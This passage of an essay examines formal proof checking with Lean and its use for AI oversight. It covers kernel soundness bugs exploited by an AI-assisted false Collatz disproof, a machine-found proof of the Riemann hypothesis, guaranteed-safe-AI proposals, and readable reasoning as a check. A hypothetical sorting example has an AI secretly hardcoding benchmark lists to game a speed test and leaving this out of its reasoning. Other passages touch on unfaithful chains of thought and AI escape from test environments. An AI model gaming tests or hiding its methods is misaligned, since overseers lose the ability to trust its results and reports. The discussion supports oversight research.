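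Relying on what the screen shows is riskier. Lean's editor puts blue check marks next to a theorem once Lean has accepted a proof, and the manual says these are enough for everyday work. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed those marks beside a tiny bogus proof of that theorem. The fault was outside the kernel and affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers fixed it in the next stable version.

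### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

A fault in the kernel is more serious, because everything else depends on the kernel. One came to light in July 2026 through the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, the numbers are 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

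On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the conjecture in Lean, produced with the help of AI. The disproof was wrong, but it contained no "sorry", and both Lean and nanoda accepted it. Nanoda is the main independent checker for Lean proofs, and Chris Bailey wrote it in a different programming language.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, describes what happened in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's code to a short proof of "False", Lean's standard example of an unprovable statement. This showed that the disproof did not depend on anything about the Collatz conjecture. The same trick could have proved any statement, including the conjecture itself. Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

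The kernel had failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition. Ordinary Lean code couldn't exploit this, because an earlier stage of Lean catches the problem. Kumar's code bypassed that stage by sending the definition straight to the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that the exploit worked even against comparator.

Nanoda did check the part that the kernel missed, but the week-old copy that accepted the disproof had an unrelated bug, which had only just been fixed in newer copies. The disproof used both bugs by placing something the old nanoda wrongly allowed in the part the kernel never inspected. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had modelled that part on the kernel's code.

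If two checkers each missed one false proof in 1,000, and their misses were unrelated, both would miss only one in a million. That calculation fails if an AI system can keep trying until it finds a proof that gets past both. Kumar believed the two bugs became known at nearly the same time by coincidence, but he couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report about nanoda.

But a checker's faults are much easier to correct than a reader's. Once the developers fixed the kernel, it rejected that trick every time, and anyone could recheck old proofs with the new version.

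In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that had passed a proof assistant's kernel. He compared carrying full proof records for such checkers to towing a spare car that breaks down along with the first.

Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found several more kernel bugs with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, and that nanoda caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson, although Selsam was looking for bugs, and nanoda did not expose a false proof that anyone had been relying on.

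Paulson's main complaint is that some kernels do too much. In Lean and Rocq, the kernel contains rules for defining data structures and recursive functions (functions that refer to themselves). Paulson traces several soundness bugs in Rocq to how its kernel handled recursive functions defined by cases. Isabelle and HOL Light start from a few simple axioms and build such definitions outside the kernel, so a mistake in that work can't lead to a contradiction. This approach takes a lot of tedious work and doesn't guarantee a perfect kernel. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, more than HOL Light has.

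AI is making such bugs easier to find. A week before the Collatz fix, Lean's developers repaired another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (The Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026). That bug did not affect people who used comparator.

Lean's developers responded by adding checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four that now come with Lean. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under close human supervision, and also wrote a formal proof that con-leche is consistent, meaning it can't accept contradictory theorems. Another, con-ron, is a translation of con-leche into a different programming language, which protects against faults in the software that turns con-leche into a working program.

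Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, which assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, so people still have to trust the kernel and that assumption. But they need to trust less than before, because a false theorem would get through only if the official kernel had accepted a wrong proof about con-leche and con-leche also accepted the false theorem.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis with no paper

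The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that every zero of the zeta function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has real part 1/2. The zeta function is closely connected to how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had tried to prove the hypothesis since the nineteenth century. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude.

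The proof consisted of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, and the four-page note that came with it did not contain the argument. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) reports that there was also an AI-written draft, but Alpöge thought its 250,000 pages of "slop" inappropriate to release. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) adds that Alpöge had not yet mastered the large body of mathematics around the proof.

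The formal statement was much easier to assess than the proof. In Mathlib's version, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor of the form −2(n + 1) for a natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement uses n + 1 because the natural numbers start at 0. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but Lean requires a function to have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point.

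Within a day, volunteers had put Buzzard's four questions to the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof are correct. The organisations that develop Lean and Mathlib endorsed the certification, which gives these answers:

| Question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Is the statement right? | It is Mathlib's own, and experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted it. |
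| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors. |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent tools matched the theorem to a short file that uses only Mathlib. |
| Does it exploit a kernel bug? | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted the proof. |

The mathematician Andrew Sutherland published a log of his checks, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), so that other people could repeat them. The theorem depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof checker Nanoda accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it in just over three. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron gave no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof, so Sutherland had to use a newer version of con-leche.

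He compiled the code with Lean 4.33.1, which still had the fault that Trail of Bits had found. That doesn't weaken the result, because the independent checkers worked from an exported copy of the raw proof and so did not depend on what the editor displayed.

One critic, J. L. Nielsen, objected that the proof was invalid because some of its geometric definitions were vacuous, meaning that they hold trivially. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) describes an independent audit of this objection. A vacuous definition would be a serious problem in the statement of the theorem, as the altered version of Goldbach's conjecture shows, but this statement uses only Mathlib's definitions. If a definition in the middle of the proof holds trivially, it contributes nothing, and the other steps must prove the theorem without it, or the kernels would have rejected the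 proof.

### Is a proof that nobody understands good enough?

Many mathematicians were unhappy with the new proofs even though they did not think them wrong. Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede give philosophical reasons for this in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a proof should be intelligible and that mathematicians should be able to share its ideas. In their view, a proof is special because it gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since in principle a reader can always check the proof alone.

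They accept that ordinary proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes. But mathematicians can find many of those mistakes because they understand the proofs, and they can use the ideas elsewhere. A reader can't do either with a formal proof of 17 million lines.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, reaches a similar view in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He describes a proof as a dialogue between someone who makes a claim and a sceptic who resists it at every step. Lean automates the sceptic's part. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but he considers this basically an appeal to authority, and he does not think he knows a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

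Friedman also thinks that doubting a claim improves a mathematician's intuition. In an example he borrows from the mathematician David Bessis, someone who doubts that a straight line can cross a circle at most twice can try to picture a third crossing, and failing will convince them. This method can be unreliable, since readers of the false proof about isosceles triangles also fail to picture the arrangement that refutes it. But Friedman's main point still holds. A certificate from Lean shows that a theorem is true without improving anyone's mental picture of it.

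The charge of appealing to authority is only partly fair. People who accept the Riemann proof rely on whoever wrote Mathlib's definitions and the kernels, but anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks. Mathematicians accepted long proofs on trust well before AI. Fukui points out that the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and that no referee read all of it. Its completion was announced in 1983, but one case remained open until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith settled it in more than 1,200 pages.

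DeMillo and Lipton have been making a broader argument since 1979, when they and Alan Perlis claimed that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising, generalising and using its proof. They now describe OpenAI's release as "industrial pollution" of mathematics. Their three main objections to automated proof are what they call specification, regress and utility. Buzzard's questions are practical tests of whether a formal statement is right and whether the checker can be trusted, but they don't address whether a proof is useful to people.

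DeMillo and Lipton's argument about attention would hold even if every paper were correct. People have limited time to read proofs, and a huge number of unreadable ones makes it harder to find those worth reading. Friedman reports OpenAI's figure that its models worked for an average of three hours on each result. Even at one paper a week, a specialist would need almost 14 years to read all 722.

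Formal checking can save some of that time. Readers who know that a theorem is true don't have to search the paper for a fatal mistake, and can decide whether its ideas make it worth reading. More than half of the papers came without Lean code, and these are a greater burden because somebody has to check them by hand.

Fukui, by contrast, argues that peer review is no longer needed to check whether a proof establishes a formal statement, because a kernel can do this once people have agreed on the statement and its assumptions. People are still needed to choose the right statement beforehand, which he calls "the real review", and to work out afterwards why it is true, which he calls "the real scholarship".

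Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, also has personal experience of what a formal check can find. In 2026 he submitted a long paper to a number theory journal, claiming to prove that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer declined to look for the error, saying that claimed proofs of this problem nearly always contain one and that few number theorists would agree to search for it, and advised him to formalise the argument instead. Fukui did so with the help of AI coding agents. At the last step, he had to state separately a claim that his paper had passed over. The whole argument depended on this claim, and he saw that he had never proved it.

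The reviewer had rejected the paper as implausible without finding the gap. Conversely, a journal can publish a proof that many experts still reject. Fukui's example is Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture, a problem about how whole numbers add and factorise. In 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported what they considered an irreparable gap, which Mochizuki denied. His own institute's journal excluded him from the decision and published the proof in 2021, but the wider community still has not accepted it. A formal proof could settle that kind of dispute if both sides agreed on the statement being proved.

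Some mathematicians welcome the new tools but don't think they replace understanding. András Juhász of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the goal should be to enlarge public knowledge and understanding of mathematics, whether people or AI systems make the discoveries. Mitchell Taylor explains in *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026) how he uses AI and Lean to verify his own papers and improve his research. Taylor already understands the arguments in his papers, and he uses Lean to find what he has overlooked.

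In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support formalising mathematics on a large scale but oppose rushing it, which they think would probably do lasting damage. The case of the sporadic groups suggests one way this could happen, since a wrong definition in a shared library can affect every theorem that uses it.

The Riemann hypothesis so far offers some support for the view that understanding can come later. Fukui reports that a rewritten proof appeared on 25 November with a compact edition of 112,827 lines, about 150 times shorter than the original. There is also a 265-page guide for human readers, but it assumes thirteen hypotheses on which the central inequality depends. The four colour theorem is a less encouraging precedent, because later proofs were shorter or more reliable than Appel and Haken's but still relied on a computer.

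Mathematicians may get readable accounts sooner by asking AI for them. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mastodon, quotes a commentator who predicts that people will eventually read OpenAI's proofs, correct them if necessary and write enlightening versions. The commentator also says a colleague asked Claude for a better-written version of one of the papers and got one. For the Riemann hypothesis, AI agents have already written a commentary on the compact edition, which no human had refereed when Fukui described it. The kernels that accepted the proof did not check the commentary, and a mistake in such a commentary can give readers a wrong idea of why the theorem is true, though it can't make the theorem false.

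## Formal verification and legibility as ways to oversee AI

To formally check an AI system's behaviour, someone first has to write a formal statement of how it should behave, and often a formal description of the world it acts in. By contrast, mathematicians who check a proof in Lean already agree on basic definitions, such as what a prime number is.

### Oversight by proof

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that the developers of safety-critical AI should have to supply a quantitative guarantee of its safety. They don't think testing can provide one. Evaluators studied ChatGPT for months, for example, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A guarantee would have three parts:

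- The world model describes mathematically what would happen as a result of each thing the AI might do, and how uncertain that is.
- The safety specification states which results are acceptable.
- The verifier shows that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification if the world model is right. It may supply a formal proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

For an AI that screens orders for synthetic DNA, the world model would relate molecular structures to disease. The specification would require the AI to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen, and the verifier would have to show that the risk from each accepted sequence is below a set limit.

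Under this scheme, people need to understand the specification and the proof-checking program, which can be a few hundred lines long, and they need to trust the world model. They don't need to understand the AI or the proof. The main objections concern the specification and the world model.

### Defining "harmless"

Dalrymple and colleagues themselves give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, so the specification would need an extremely detailed world model. The developer could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful, but someone would then have to find out what the chatbot believes, which is as hard as finding out whether its explanations are faithful. People also disagree about what counts as harm.

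A developer might try a simpler substitute, such as a ban on mentioning drug doses. The chatbot could obey the ban by refusing to tell a parent whether a child has swallowed a dangerous amount. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a substitute can match people's judgements in normal situations but stop matching them once a system is optimised to satisfy it. This is called Goodhart's law, and approval training is another example.

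They reply that engineers can sometimes specify how a whole system should behave even when they can't specify its parts. For example, nobody can write down exactly which images show a pedestrian, but a specification can still forbid a car from hitting one. They add that developers can make a specification stricter than necessary, or have AI systems look for cases where two proposed specifications conflict.

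Dalrymple and colleagues add that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should aim for, so theirs isn't the only one with this difficulty. That is a fair reply to people who favour training with a reward, but it is less convincing as a reply to people who favour having humans read an AI's output, because a reader can often recognise harmful advice without being able to define harm.

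### Modelling the world

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he thinks, a verifier would rarely have accurate enough data about the starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he says that a large share of human RNA is still a mystery. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post defending the programme, asks how anyone could soundly model human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit it.

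Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. When ε is 0.001, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The guarantee is still correct, but it is weak for an AI that acts for a long time without a fresh check.

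They therefore suggest running a system for limited periods, watching for signs that the world model is wrong, and keeping a simpler backup system ready. The guarantee holds only if the world model is right, and monitoring tests whether it is. This answers a commenter on the same post who objects that monitoring would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. Martinez Suñe also points out that the programme doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero, since a specification can allow a small probability of harm.

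A world model can account for human behaviour by including everything a person might do, and the system must then be safe in every case. This could work for a car, because a pedestrian may step out in any direction but can only move so fast. It is much harder for a chatbot, because no advice is provably safe if a listener might react to it in any way.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI could seriously threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case the world must be predictable enough to model. This suggests that such an AI would have an adequate model, but not that people could read or check it. It is harder to dispute their other reply, that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world and a world model at least makes them explicit.

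Some of their nearer-term proposals avoid most of these problems. For example, preventing a DNA synthesiser from making the pathogens on a fixed list mainly requires comparing sequences, whereas deciding whether an unfamiliar sequence is dangerous would require biological knowledge that nobody has yet.

### What developers have verified

Software is the easiest place to start, because a processor follows rules that people wrote down, but proofs about software used to take too much work for most projects. CompCert, a compiler that its developers proved correct in Rocq, needed eight lines of proof for every line of program, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

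In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The work started from fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that particular fuzz tests can never fail, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs.

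EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes 239 guarantees, each covering one test program. For any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer wrote into the code). Each guarantee assumes that the program runs as a single thread, has a fixed amount of memory and includes all its code in one file, and that the RISC-V processor and Linux behave as modeled in the proof.

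Testing could not establish this, because there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs of eight bytes alone. A computer trying a million per second would need more than 500,000 years to test them all.

But the guarantee is limited. A library that reads documents could misread them all and still exit normally, unless the test contains an assertion about the result. The proofs don't rule out bugs in parts of a library that the test program never uses. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) notes that the proofs also don't cover problems caused by several threads running at once, code loaded while the program runs, or faulty hardware.

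OpenNET reports about 180 million lines of proofs, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. While writing the proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the library libexpat that let certain inputs overflow the memory set aside for them. Anthropic is also publishing specifications that Claude could not prove.

In guaranteed safe AI terms, the model of the processor and Linux is the world model, the absence of crashes is the specification, and Rocq is the verifier. All three exist here because the "world" is a computer. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a similar proof for a complete program on x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. Both projects verified the compiled program instead of the source code, so nobody has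 to trust the compiler.

These proofs are written by an AI, but they are about ordinary software rather than the AI's behavior. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. Verified software could still limit the damage a badly behaved AI can do by removing bugs it could use to break out of its test environment.

### Shorter proofs from better explanations

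A few researchers have proved properties of neural networks themselves. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) studied very small networks that take several numbers and output the largest. They wanted to prove that a network is correct on at least a certain share of inputs.

The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible input. With four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million. Suppose someone works out that the network always gives more weight to the larger of two numbers, and that it then copies the number with the most weight. In simplified terms, a proof could then check the weights for each of the 2,016 pairs of different numbers, check the copying for each of the 64 numbers, and work out how much the remaining effects could interfere. Gross and colleagues found that a better understanding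 of the network led to shorter proofs.

A wrong explanation weakens the guarantee such a proof gives, but the proof is still valid. If the network is right 99% of the time but the explanation is only enough to prove that it is right at least 60% of the time, the explanation has probably missed something. Gross and colleagues therefore suggest using the strength of the guarantee to grade how faithful an explanation is. Of the ways to test an explanation of a network, this comes closest to a formal check of faithfulness. However, it applies to researchers' explanations of a network, not to a chain of thought that a model writes about itself.

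The grade can also be too harsh. Suppose 100 small, unexplained effects each shift the network's score by 0.1, up or down at random. Together they will typically shift it by about 1, but a proof has to allow for all of them pushing the same way, for a total shift of 10. Gross and colleagues consider this build-up of unexplained errors a key obstacle. One possible solution is to estimate what typically happens instead, but this would give up the worst-case guarantee.

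Their networks had a single layer and lacked several standard components of a language model. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists later work on the method by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. It argues that the method can grade any mechanistic explanation, however someone arrived at it. Grading an explanation in this way is still far from proving that a chatbot is honest.

### The case for readable reasoning

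Most of what people ask AI systems to do has no formal specification. If a model advises a company to settle a lawsuit, a proof checker has nothing to check the advice against, but a lawyer can read the argument and notice that it leaves out a deadline. Even when there is a specification, a proof covers only the properties it states, while a reader can also notice problems that nobody thought to rule out in advance.

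Written reasoning can also reveal a model's intentions, such as a plan to deceive the user, even if everything the model has done so far meets its specification.

But all this works only if readers notice errors and the text is faithful to the model's actual reasoning. The reader experiments and hint tests give reasons to doubt both. Prover-verifier training may help readers notice errors, but it doesn't reward faithfulness.

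The two methods compare as follows:

| | Formal verification | Reading the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What is checked | whether the output meets a written specification | whether the argument holds up and the stated aims are acceptable |
| What people must trust | the specification, the world model and the checker | the reader's judgement and the faithfulness of the text |
| Gaps it catches | every unjustified step between the assumptions and the specification | the ones a reader notices, including gaps in the specification |
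| What it cannot see | motives, and any harm the specification leaves out | anything the model does not write down, and errors too subtle for the reader |
| Cost | a lot of work on specifications and proofs, though AI now does much of it | little preparation, but someone's time for every answer |
| Scope | mathematics, software and machines with clear rules | almost any question people can discuss |

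### A sorting function

Suppose a company asks an AI for a function that sorts a list of numbers. The AI writes a merge sort, which splits the list in two, sorts each half in the same way and merges the results. The AI explains that the function merges two halves by repeatedly comparing their first remaining numbers and taking the smaller one.

This explanation is easy to follow, but it leaves out what happens when the two numbers are equal. The AI's code then keeps only one of them, so the list 3, 1, 3 becomes 1, 3. A careful reader might ask about ties, but a hurried one would probably accept the explanation, and any test without repeated numbers will pass.

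The company could ask for a proof in Lean instead. Here are two possible specifications:

```
def OrderOnly (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)

def Sorts (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (f xs).Perm xs
```

OrderOnly requires that no number in the output is greater than a later one. The faulty function meets this specification, and so does a function that always returns an empty list. Sorts also requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. The faulty function fails this requirement because it turns 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3, which drops a 3. Lean would therefore reject any attempted proof that the function meets Sorts.

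The company still needs somebody to notice that OrderOnly leaves out a condition. That is the same kind of task as noticing that the explanation leaves out ties, but the specification is two lines long and stays the same no matter how complicated the code becomes.

Suppose the AI fixes the bug but also finds out which ten lists the company will use to measure the function's speed. It stores the sorted versions of those lists in a table so the function can return them immediately. The function sorts every list correctly, so it meets Sorts and Lean accepts the proof, but the speed test no longer measures how fast it sorts other lists. A reader will catch the trick at once if the AI's chain of thought mentions the table. Otherwise, neither reading the chain of thought nor checking the proof will reveal it, and someone has to inspect the code or time it on new lists.

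A specification can also be wrong about what the customer wants. If the company sorts invoices by date, it may expect invoices from the same day to stay in their original order, but a version of Sorts for invoices would allow them to change places. The company might discover this only when it reads a plain explanation of how the function handles ties.

### Combining the two

One way to combine the methods is to let AI write the code and the proof while people read only the specification. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. He adds that it doesn't matter if the AI hallucinates in a proof, because the checker will reject anything invalid. Apart from occasional bugs in the checker, he is right as long as the specification is the intended one, which it wasn't for some of OpenAI's papers.

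AI can also help to write specifications. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports that Claude Code produced "arguably valid" specifications for 98.8% of the problems in CLEVER, a set of programming tasks in Lean. At that rate, about 12 in every 1,000 specifications would be wrong, and a kernel could not detect them. The share of valid specifications would probably be lower for requests less clear than benchmark problems.

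In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss a less ambitious use. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal version of a software toolkit. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but note that it doesn't show the toolkit is correct, because a proof covers only the formal version and the specification Claude chose. They think specifications and formal models are now the bottleneck, since proofs have become much easier to produce.

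Even a correct formal model written by AI may be very hard to prove anything about, as *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* explains. For example, proof assistants often make it easy to reason about a list from the front but difficult from the back, so an author who wants to prove things about a sorting function may have to write it in a particular direction.

Specifications can catch errors that tests miss. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs Not Just Tests* examines bugs that developers had accepted into real software projects and later fixed. For these bugs, a formal specification could distinguish the buggy code from the fixed code, but the project's own tests could not. A specification that excludes a bug is easier to write when the bug is already known, so this doesn't show how many unknown bugs a specification would catch.

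Anthropic's project used another combination, building the specifications from tests that people had already written. The people who wrote the fuzz tests had defined what counted as a failure, and the proofs applied that definition to every input within the limits. Testing can also check a specification. Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a formal proof that it follows the rules of CPython, the standard version. OpenNET reports that the interpreter and CPython gave the same results on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The differences on the rest, roughly 850 programs, were known special cases. The proof alone could not have revealed these differences, because it compared the interpreter with a formal description of CPython and not with CPython itself.

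Translating a model's written reasoning into formal steps can also expose gaps, as Fukui found with his own magic-square argument. This works best for mathematics and code, but the translator may silently repair a gap or change what a step means. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training a translator and a prover together, and treating a translated statement as correct if the prover can prove it and it is useful in the same places as the original. The second condition matters because a mistranslation can make a statement easier to prove.

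Even a perfect translation would not show that the model had used those steps. One way around this is to stop relying on the model. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a small network that had learned to add numbers. Researchers automatically extracted an algorithm from it as Python code, then used Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, to prove that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including ones the network never saw in training.

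That proof covers the code, not the network, which might still make mistakes. But if people run the code instead of the network, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest for some parts of AI systems, the code no longer has to describe accurately what the network did. For example, Claude said it added by carrying the 1, which was apparently false, but a program that carries the 1 would add correctly. Replacing the network with code only works for tasks that someone can turn into a verifiable program, and nobody has done that for giving advice.
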